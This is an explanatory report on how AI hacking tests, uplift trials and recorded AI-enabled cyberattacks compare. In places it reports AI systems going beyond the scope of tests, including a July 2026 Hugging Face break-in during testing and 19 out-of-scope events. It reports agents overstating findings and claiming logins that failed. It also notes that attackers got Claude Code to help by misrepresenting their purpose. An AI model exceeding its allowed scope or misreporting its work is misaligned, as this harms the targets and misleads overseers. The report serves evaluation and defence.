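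Several models found serious flaws that AISI's engineers had missed. One found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, for under £150 in model fees. The engineers thought a routine review would probably not have caught it. This is good evidence that the ability to chain steps carries over from ranges to at least one real system, which had the cloud services that Zero Energy lacked.

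The models' reports were less reliable when the models only read the source code. This method produced the most warnings of high or critical severity, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers spent so long sorting them that this method took the most human hours, even though it was the easiest to set up. Letting the agent try its ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results, because it was clear when an attack failed.

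The exercise also provides a little evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent, so an organisation relying on it might not have discovered the attack until the data was gone. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. Those alerts would have given staff a chance to respond, but the exercise didn't measure whether they would have acted in time.

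*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a much larger target, a university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours, and counted the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models running in parallel, and a separate step checks their reports. The researchers gave points for each flaw based on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

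| Tester | Cybench | Valid reports | Score on the university network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS, several models | not tested | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Ten professionals | not tested | 69 of 71 | 25.4 to 111.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The version with GPT-5 beat five of them and cost about $18 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional.

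Cybench scores would not have predicted how much the agent software mattered on the live network. GPT-5 solved nearly the same share of Cybench puzzles with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent, a simpler program, but on the live network it scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues had expected this because they built ARTEMIS to manage long, complicated jobs, and a puzzle on a single machine doesn't require that kind of management.

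The study also makes a low puzzle score less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved only 35% of Cybench with CyAgent, did most of the detailed work in the better version of ARTEMIS. A model like that is still unlikely to break into a hardened browser. But a big university network has outdated servers and default passwords, and an attacker who can search all of it may need only one neglected machine.

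About a third of the agents' reports were false, compared with 3% of the professionals'. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. For a company that hires an AI tester, false reports waste staff time. They could be a bigger problem for an attacker on a watched network, who will keep using a password they wrongly believe works and may set off alarms.

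Lin and colleagues' sample was too small for statistical tests, and each agent's score comes from one run. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models compare with professionals. The bigger problem for judging attacks on defended organisations is that, although the network was real, the university's IT staff knew about the test. When the security systems flagged an action that they would normally have blocked, the staff approved it by hand.

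### Adding defenders

Sperisen and colleagues argue that hacking evaluations must include active defenders, and AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response. The case for this is strong, because progress through undefended networks is a doubtful guide to progress in staying hidden. Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, yet the two models were about equally successful at evading detection on Irregular's small tasks. Having defenders look for the intruder is the most direct way to measure how well a model stays hidden.

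The result of a test on a defended network depends on the defender as well as the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' AI defenders, for example, ranged from completely effective to useless. A 40% success rate against defended networks would therefore mean little without a description of the defenders.

Human defenders are the most realistic, but they are expensive. Computer Weekly describes an exercise at NATO's cyber defence centre in which human teams defend a simulated energy provider against human attackers. That part of the exercise alone used about 70 physical industrial devices and 100 virtual machines. For Zero Energy, 12 runs at the median time of 15.4 hours take about 185 hours. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for professional testers, one analyst on watch throughout would cost about $11,000, compared with roughly $2,000 for the model. GPT-6 Astra's slower runs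 would take about 470 hours, or $28,000 for one analyst, and a realistic team would have several.

Analysts who had watched the first attack would recognise the second, so a fair test would need a new team or a new network for each run. Ghanem pointed out that most of the people who can build realistic defended networks are busy defending real ones.

AI defenders are cheaper than human ones, and testers can reset them after every run. But they may not behave like the defences companies have now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An AI defender with full control of a practice network might therefore respond faster than a real company would allow, making the attacking model look less dangerous than it is. Testers would also need to keep the same defender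 from year to year, or they couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from better attackers or better defenders.

Letting models attack live networks with real staff would be a more realistic test, but a model that went beyond the test's scope could do more harm there. In August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a test on AISI's practice networks. It had identified 19 such events, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

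A reasonable compromise is to test models on one network at a few fixed levels of defence: none, automated alerts only, and a team of ordinary skill. Testers could report a success rate for each level, and an organisation could look up the one closest to its own. A dozen runs per level can be enough to detect a large effect. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts without defenders and 6 of 12 with them, the p-value would be about 0.01. Smaller effects would need more runs, but a developer deciding whether a model threatens defended companies mainly needs to know whether defenders stop most of its attacks or hardly any.

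Testers could get evidence even sooner by giving analysts the logs of finished runs and asking when they would have intervened. This would probably overestimate defenders, because the analysts would know that an attack had taken place and the model would not have needed to hide. If they still noticed nothing until the final hour, that would suggest that defended organisations are vulnerable too.

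## Do a model's own scores predict what people can do with its help?

In the hacking tests so far, the model did most of the work itself. But many of the dangers that developers plan for involve a person acting on a model's advice, especially in biology, where someone has to do the laboratory work. A model's score predicts that person's success only if the person can get good answers out of the model, notice the bad ones and do the rest of the work. The score could also understate the person's chances, because people sometimes catch mistakes that would stop a model working alone.

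### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group gets the model, and the control group usually gets the ordinary internet, because someone without a model can still use a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except access to the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who used AI might differ from those who didn't, for example in how much they already knew.

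Researchers report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. If success rises from 20% to 30%, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 times. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the uplift is 0.4 percentage points, or 5 times, and 199 people in 200 still fail.

The control group's tools determine what a trial measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared novices using its model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. This comparison measures how much danger Beam would add, which Reflection needs to know before a release. But if both models helped novices by the same large amount, the trial would find no uplift.

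Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of how much AI helps people. Some of the problems with these trials are specific to AI. It is hard to keep a control group away from AI when search engines include it, and a developer may update the model halfway through the study. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users work with a model today and how well they would work with it after a few years of practice. A trial before release measures only how well people use the model today, but the decision to release it also depends on what they will learn to do with it.

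### Better than virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test uses the same kind of troubleshooting questions as OpenAI's virology set. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

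Models also help novices do better on such tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternately with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks on a computer. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio.

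On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices. The novices could also have copied a model's answers, so their scores don't show that they had learned any virology.

Many of the novices would have scored higher if they had submitted a model's answers unchanged. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 61%, and novices with access to models scored 42%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more tended to do better. A person who can't judge an answer may make it worse by second-guessing it. The novices also had several models to choose from and didn't know which was best.

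In one long virology task, contrary to the trend, novices scored lower with models (53%) than without them (58%). Both groups received the key scientific paper, so finding the right information may account for much of the help that models give on written tasks. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

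In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The models included o3, Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, which Zhang and colleagues also used, so the two studies tested help from much the same models on different tasks.

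Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants had no teacher or written procedures but could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

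Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

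The p-value of 0.76 means that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them 76% of the time. The trial therefore found no evidence that models help novices complete the core tasks, but with only nine successes in total, it couldn't rule out that they help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

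Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the trial was large enough for those rates. At the rates they observed, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

The result does rule out a very large effect. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the model group, about 21 people, to complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. They also expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, so they underestimated how hard the work was for both groups.

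Other measures suggest modest help. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates at that task is statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and leaving out the others partly undoes the random assignment. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who gets ahead early is likely to stay ahead.

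After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold effect is therefore unlikely for these models and users. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. No trial can directly measure how uplift affects that likelihood.

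### Different outcomes, different uplift

Studies with models of the same generation have found very different amounts of uplift, depending on what the researchers scored. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier results, including an Anthropic trial that measured novices' progress in planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

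| What the researchers scored | Models | Result with models compared with the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written answers and computer tasks | o3, Opus 4 and others | 3.4 times as accurate |
| Plans for acquiring a weapon | Opus 4 | 2.53 times |
| Plans for acquiring a weapon | Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times |
| A typical laboratory task | Models of mid-2025 | 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Models of mid-2025 | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |

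The uplift is larger for written work than for laboratory work. The trials also had different kinds of participants, and the intervals for the laboratory results are wide, so the table shouldn't be used to convert a written result into a laboratory one. Still, it suggests that a developer who measures only written work will probably overestimate how much a novice gains in the laboratory. Anthropic's planning trial contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That decision was defensible as a precaution, but the trial measured written work, where uplift is largest. Two earlier laboratory pilots, with eight and ten people, found no clear effect, but they were too small to detect anything except a very large one.

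Results for newer models still come mostly from written exercises. In Reflection's trial, novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan, and experts checked whether it covered 14 areas needed for success. The company acknowledges that this check does not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plan would work. In November 2026 its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

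### Was it the hands or the advice?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that novices lack hands-on skill. Biologists learn partly by watching and doing, and a chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like without making a novice good at recognising them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation.

The cell-growing results fit it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Novices struggled much more with assembling DNA, part of which is done on a computer.

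Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, so fewer of the 44 failures were due to poor lab technique than the original figures had suggested.

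Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) therefore succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) overall. At that higher rate, about 23 of the 56 would have succeeded if everyone had had a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But bad advice clearly caused some of the failures, and a better model could correct that advice even if people's lab skills stayed the same.

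Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect new trials could find more uplift. Nobody can estimate the size of any increase from the old conversations, though, because people with better plans would still have to carry them out.

Novices may also fail to get all the help a model can give. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded a picture of their work, even though the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so encouraging novices to use them more might not have helped.

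Newer models still need some guidance from an expert. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could give such a hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know that one was needed. Trials with novices may therefore understate how much a model helps trained people, who also have fewer problems with hands-on lab work.

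The written tests capture little of this because their questions come from experts, who know the right terms and include the relevant facts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Its benchmark uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. These questions are more realistic, but the model still answers them without a novice involved.

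### Chatbots in 2025, agents in 2026

Hacking happens on a computer, so the need for hands-on skill can't explain a lack of uplift there. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

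The trial found mostly statistically insignificant uplift. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. An 18-point increase would matter a great deal if the figure were accurate, but small groups make it very uncertain. For example, if 38% of 40 novices with AI finished and 20% of 40 without it did, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points. That range includes zero, so the increase would be statistically insignificant.

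Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore understates the help someone could get from a model without safeguards.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published the retest, in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues put the total cost at less than $20. They used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

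The retest was not an uplift trial, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible given how little they themselves contributed. One success built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. The original trial's control group still shows how rarely people finish the harder chains without AI.

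Newer models can't be the whole explanation. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a contest in April 2025, five months before RAND's trial began, in which five of eight teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 hacking challenges. Those challenges were different, and the people who entered the agents probably knew more than RAND's novices, so the contest doesn't show that an agent would have solved RAND's challenges in 2025. But it suggests that a chatbot was already a weak way to use a model for hacking. Researchers could measure how much the newer models and the switch from chatbots to agents each contributed by running the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges and giving new volunteers the 2026 models as chatbots.

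With a chatbot, the user has to understand each suggestion, type it in correctly and report what happened. An agent does all of that itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. Once an agent can complete a whole task, its own score predicts what a novice could do with it better than a trial in which novices had only a chatbot. The results of a careful human trial can be accurate for the chatbots tested but a very poor guide to the danger a few months later.

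### Why results from the bench last longer

An agent can operate a computer for a novice but can't yet do most of the novice's laboratory work. Cells also take time to grow, so a mistake may not show up for days. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that professional scientists use AI a lot but likewise get less help from it in the laboratory.

Automated laboratories could narrow the difference. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The test used harmless organisms and took place entirely in simulation, so it did not show whether a robot could do the physical work. If people could hand a physical experiment to an agent as easily as RAND's researchers handed over a hacking challenge, trials of novices with chatbots would become a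 poor guide to what people can do with AI in biology too.

Some of the bench results could go out of date much sooner. Rodriguez and colleagues saw the 2025 models fail at choosing materials and planning an experiment, which are both computer work. Testers could give each new model the same planning problems within days, using the questions that novices actually asked. Repeating the whole trial would take far more work, since Active Site's participants spent about 23,000 hours in its laboratory. It would make sense to repeat it when a new model does much better on the planning problems, or when people start using models in a new way.

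For computer work, it is practical to keep testing people as well as models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), volunteers had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but the design suits a fast-changing field because researchers can keep the task and add a group for each new model.

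## How do test results compare with recorded attacks?

Hacking tests are meant to predict what attackers could do with a model, so the most important check is to compare them with recorded attacks. Attackers used AI to break into ordinary organisations while models still failed most hard hacking tests, so the low scores of early 2025 understated the risk. With hardened software, success in tests has so far come first. Models exploited complete browsers in tests in April 2026, but by the middle of the year attackers were not clearly using more zero-days than before. Both findings are uncertain because attacks are much harder to count than test results.

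### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group got the model to cooperate by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

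Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was between 10% and 17%. The model caused some of the group's difficulties. It often overstated its findings, reported login details that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. The AI agents that competed with professionals on a university network had the same weakness.

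The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much harm it added. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work on each intrusion, the same team can attempt five to ten times as many, provided nothing else limits it. Checking false reports reduces that gain.

Tests from that time gave little reason to expect this campaign. Months later, the newer Opus 4.6 still couldn't finish AISI's 32-step practice network, and RAND's trial, which began in the same month as the campaign, found little clear uplift. But Opus 4.6 worked alone and RAND's volunteers had only chatbots, while the spies had an agent and the skill to help it when it got stuck. They also needed only a few of their about 30 targets to be weak. Some of those targets presumably had security teams, though, which the practice network lacked.

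### Why attacks are hard to count

Testers can log every attempt, including the failures, but nobody can do that for real attacks, and many successful intrusions stay hidden for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises the breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The victim noticed the intrusion first in 52% of cases, outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when they were discovered, but the median in espionage cases was 122 days. An espionage intrusion that began on 1 August 2026 and stayed hidden for 122 days would be discovered on 1 December, so it is too early to judge what spies have done with the models of autumn 2026.

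Decoys help a little because they can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and watches what attackers do to them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and that the decoys caught attacks on 61 of them. The decoys mostly catch attackers who scan the internet widely, and would probably miss a spy interested in one ministry.

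An AI company can sometimes count an attacker's targets because it sees the operation from the attacker's side. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and related organisations in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. That is two or three times the Chinese group's success rate, but this doesn't show that the models had become two or three times as good. A political party may be easier to break into than a large technology company, and Anthropic may not have used the same standard of success in both cases.

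It can also be unclear whether an attacker used AI at all. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that Google believed AI had helped develop. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. An attacker who deleted those would have left much less evidence. The style is also better evidence that a model wrote the code than that it found the flaw. Google argues that AI helped find the flaw partly because it was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that current models are good at spotting.

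The case shows that a working exploit may achieve little. This one was useful only to someone who already had a victim's login details. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them.

The evidence of AI use in attacks comes largely from AI companies' own analyses, as Bengio and colleagues note, and each company sees only part of the use of its own models. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, worked for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the hacktivist's traffic was mixed with theirs. Nobody sees what attackers do with a model they have downloaded, and at least one such model is capable enough for this gap to matter. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) discusses a new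 benchmark from the consultancy Booz Allen, in which a model must take over a practice network of Windows machines. By Sanabria's reading of the results, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra succeeded reliably, and the freely downloadable GLM-5.2 succeeded some of the time.

Safeguards further weaken the link between ability and recorded use. Anthropic had restricted its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the models with the highest scores were the hardest for attackers to use. It found no hacking misuse of either model between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If a developer correctly predicts that a model is dangerous and then restricts it effectively, the prediction will look like a false alarm.

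CSIS describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI models carried out while being tested, without a human attacker. The incident shows that models of that generation could compromise at least one working company, but not how many others would have kept them out.

For biology, there is hardly anything to compare the tests with. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WDBO, said Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. A blocked request is evidence of what someone wanted to do, but not of whether they would have succeeded. A year without attacks would be weak evidence too, because if attacks occur at random, the true average could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence.

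### Tests and attacks, side by side

At least one serious case came before the espionage campaign. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. Anthropic identified that operation in June 2025. In November, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reported that attackers had begun deploying malware that uses AI while it runs.

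| Period | Test results | Recorded attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | Almost no successes on Irregular's hard tasks | One low-skilled criminal extorts 17 organisations |
| Autumn 2025 | Best score on Cybench reaches 82% | A Chinese state group targets about 30 organisations and enters a handful |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview exploits every major browser and sometimes finishes a 32-step network attack | A lone hacktivist enters at least 14 of 42 targets; criminals prepare a zero-day exploit, probably with AI |
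| Summer 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has reached Critical | Anthropic disrupts the last of a series of operations, some of them state-linked, that relied on AI agents |

Anthropic links one of the operations to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its AI agents automatically altered the malware whenever security products detected it. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described one of the group's methods. Outside confirmation like this is rare, but it supports Anthropic's account of the attack more than its account of what the AI did.

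Another group, whose operators spoke Chinese, targeted about fifty organisations. At least two of its members were undergraduates. One of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month, and the group tried exploits for such equipment on several governments' systems. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those attempts worked.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% got help with building tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used a model to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is much of what a practice network tests. If most attackers do that part themselves,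 a model's failure on a practice network does little to show that it couldn't help them.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. With 832 accounts, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

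### Did the scores run ahead of the harm?

Sanabria thinks attackers have little use for the AI abilities that attract the most attention. Criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old, so they have no reason to pay for a model to find new ones. Kutscher (2026) similarly writes in *M-Trends 2026* that most of the successful intrusions Mandiant investigated still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, and doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

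The number of zero-days in use supports this, at least for 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 that attackers exploited that year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Financially motivated groups accounted for only nine. Browsers made up less than a tenth of the total, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues think this is both because browser defences are working and because attackers have become better at hiding, but a count of detected zero-days can't separate the two explanations.

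The bigger problem is that the 2025 count ends in December, four months before Anthropic reported exploits for complete browsers, so it can't show whether attackers have since done the same.

Figures for the first half of 2026 are closer to the right period but harder to compare. The security company Forescout counts 54 flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days. In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 23.4% of the 495 flaws, or about 116, by the day of publication. The second count is about twice the first, even though both cover the same six months, because a flaw can have a patch before its official publication and because the companies draw on different sources. Doubling Forescout's 54 gives 108 a year, more than Google's 90 for 2025, but the difference could easily come from comparing two companies' counts.

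Following one source over time is safer. Garrity finds that newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year, while published flaws rose 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in earlier periods. That number should have risen if attackers had been turning new flaws into exploits on a large scale. Attackers also kept exploiting old flaws. Forescout reports that 46% of the flaws the US government's cybersecurity agency added to its list of exploited flaws had been published before 2026.

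Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But most of these discoveries presumably came from defenders, who report flaws so that maintainers can fix them. The low rate is therefore no evidence that models would be poor at finding flaws for attackers, who wouldn't report them. Some of the flaws were also only weeks old when Garrity counted them, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

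### Are attackers getting faster?

In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share that attackers had exploited by publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Both can happen if attackers exploit more flaws within a few weeks of publication, and fewer by publication day or after many months.

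Mandiant estimated that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that on average the attack came a week before the patch. Kutscher concludes that attackers now "routinely" attack before the patch. A mean alone doesn't establish that, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many late ones. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it, the mean is (9 × 3 − 100) ÷ 10, or −7.3 days.

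It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the fall in time to exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the mean was 63 days in 2018. Models could barely write exploits for most of the time since then, so something else must have been lowering it.

### Did real use confirm the tests?

The opposite view is that attackers did what the tests had predicted, only a few months later. Some evidence on exploits supports this view. In January 2026, models wrote dozens of exploits for a small interpreter, and four months later Google found a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably written with AI. The hacktivist also exploited a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software, on at least four sites. These cases are few, but few would be expected if attackers had only just acquired the ability.

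Test scores couldn't have predicted these whole intrusions, because the intrusions happened earlier or at the same time. The extortion of 17 organisations took place before models could solve Irregular's hard tasks, and the Chinese campaign took place while CTF scores were still rising.

The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of attack require different abilities from a model. An attacker with stolen passwords and a list of badly maintained targets needs an agent that does routine work quickly, and models could do that before they could solve hard puzzles. Anthropic says the methods in its 2026 cases were familiar and that AI had changed their cost. In several of its most serious cases, a person also directed every step. Attackers need a model that is good at writing exploits only when easier methods fail, and so far those methods still work on enough targets.

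If this is right, the lack of a surge in zero-days isn't strong evidence against the tests. Models' new abilities may be hard to use in practice, or attackers may not need them yet. Faster patching of old flaws would help show which explanation is right, because the use of zero-days should then rise if attackers simply had no need of them before.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

Developers can't wait for attacks to confirm a test, so some researchers try to calculate the risk in advance. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the companies' hacking thresholds and found many of them only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. Meta's framework, for example, lists the ability to solve complex CTF challenges at a professional level as what would make possible the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. The evidence from CTFs so far gives little support for that inference.

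Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate risk. The analyst breaks a risk down into variables and draws an arrow from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Some of these probabilities come from test results, and others come from incident records or experts. When new evidence arrives, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the whole network. In a case study on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), the variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them, how many they can send, and how well defences keep up.

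A much simpler model is enough to show where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many extra break-ins a new model would cause in a year:

E = a × n × s × c

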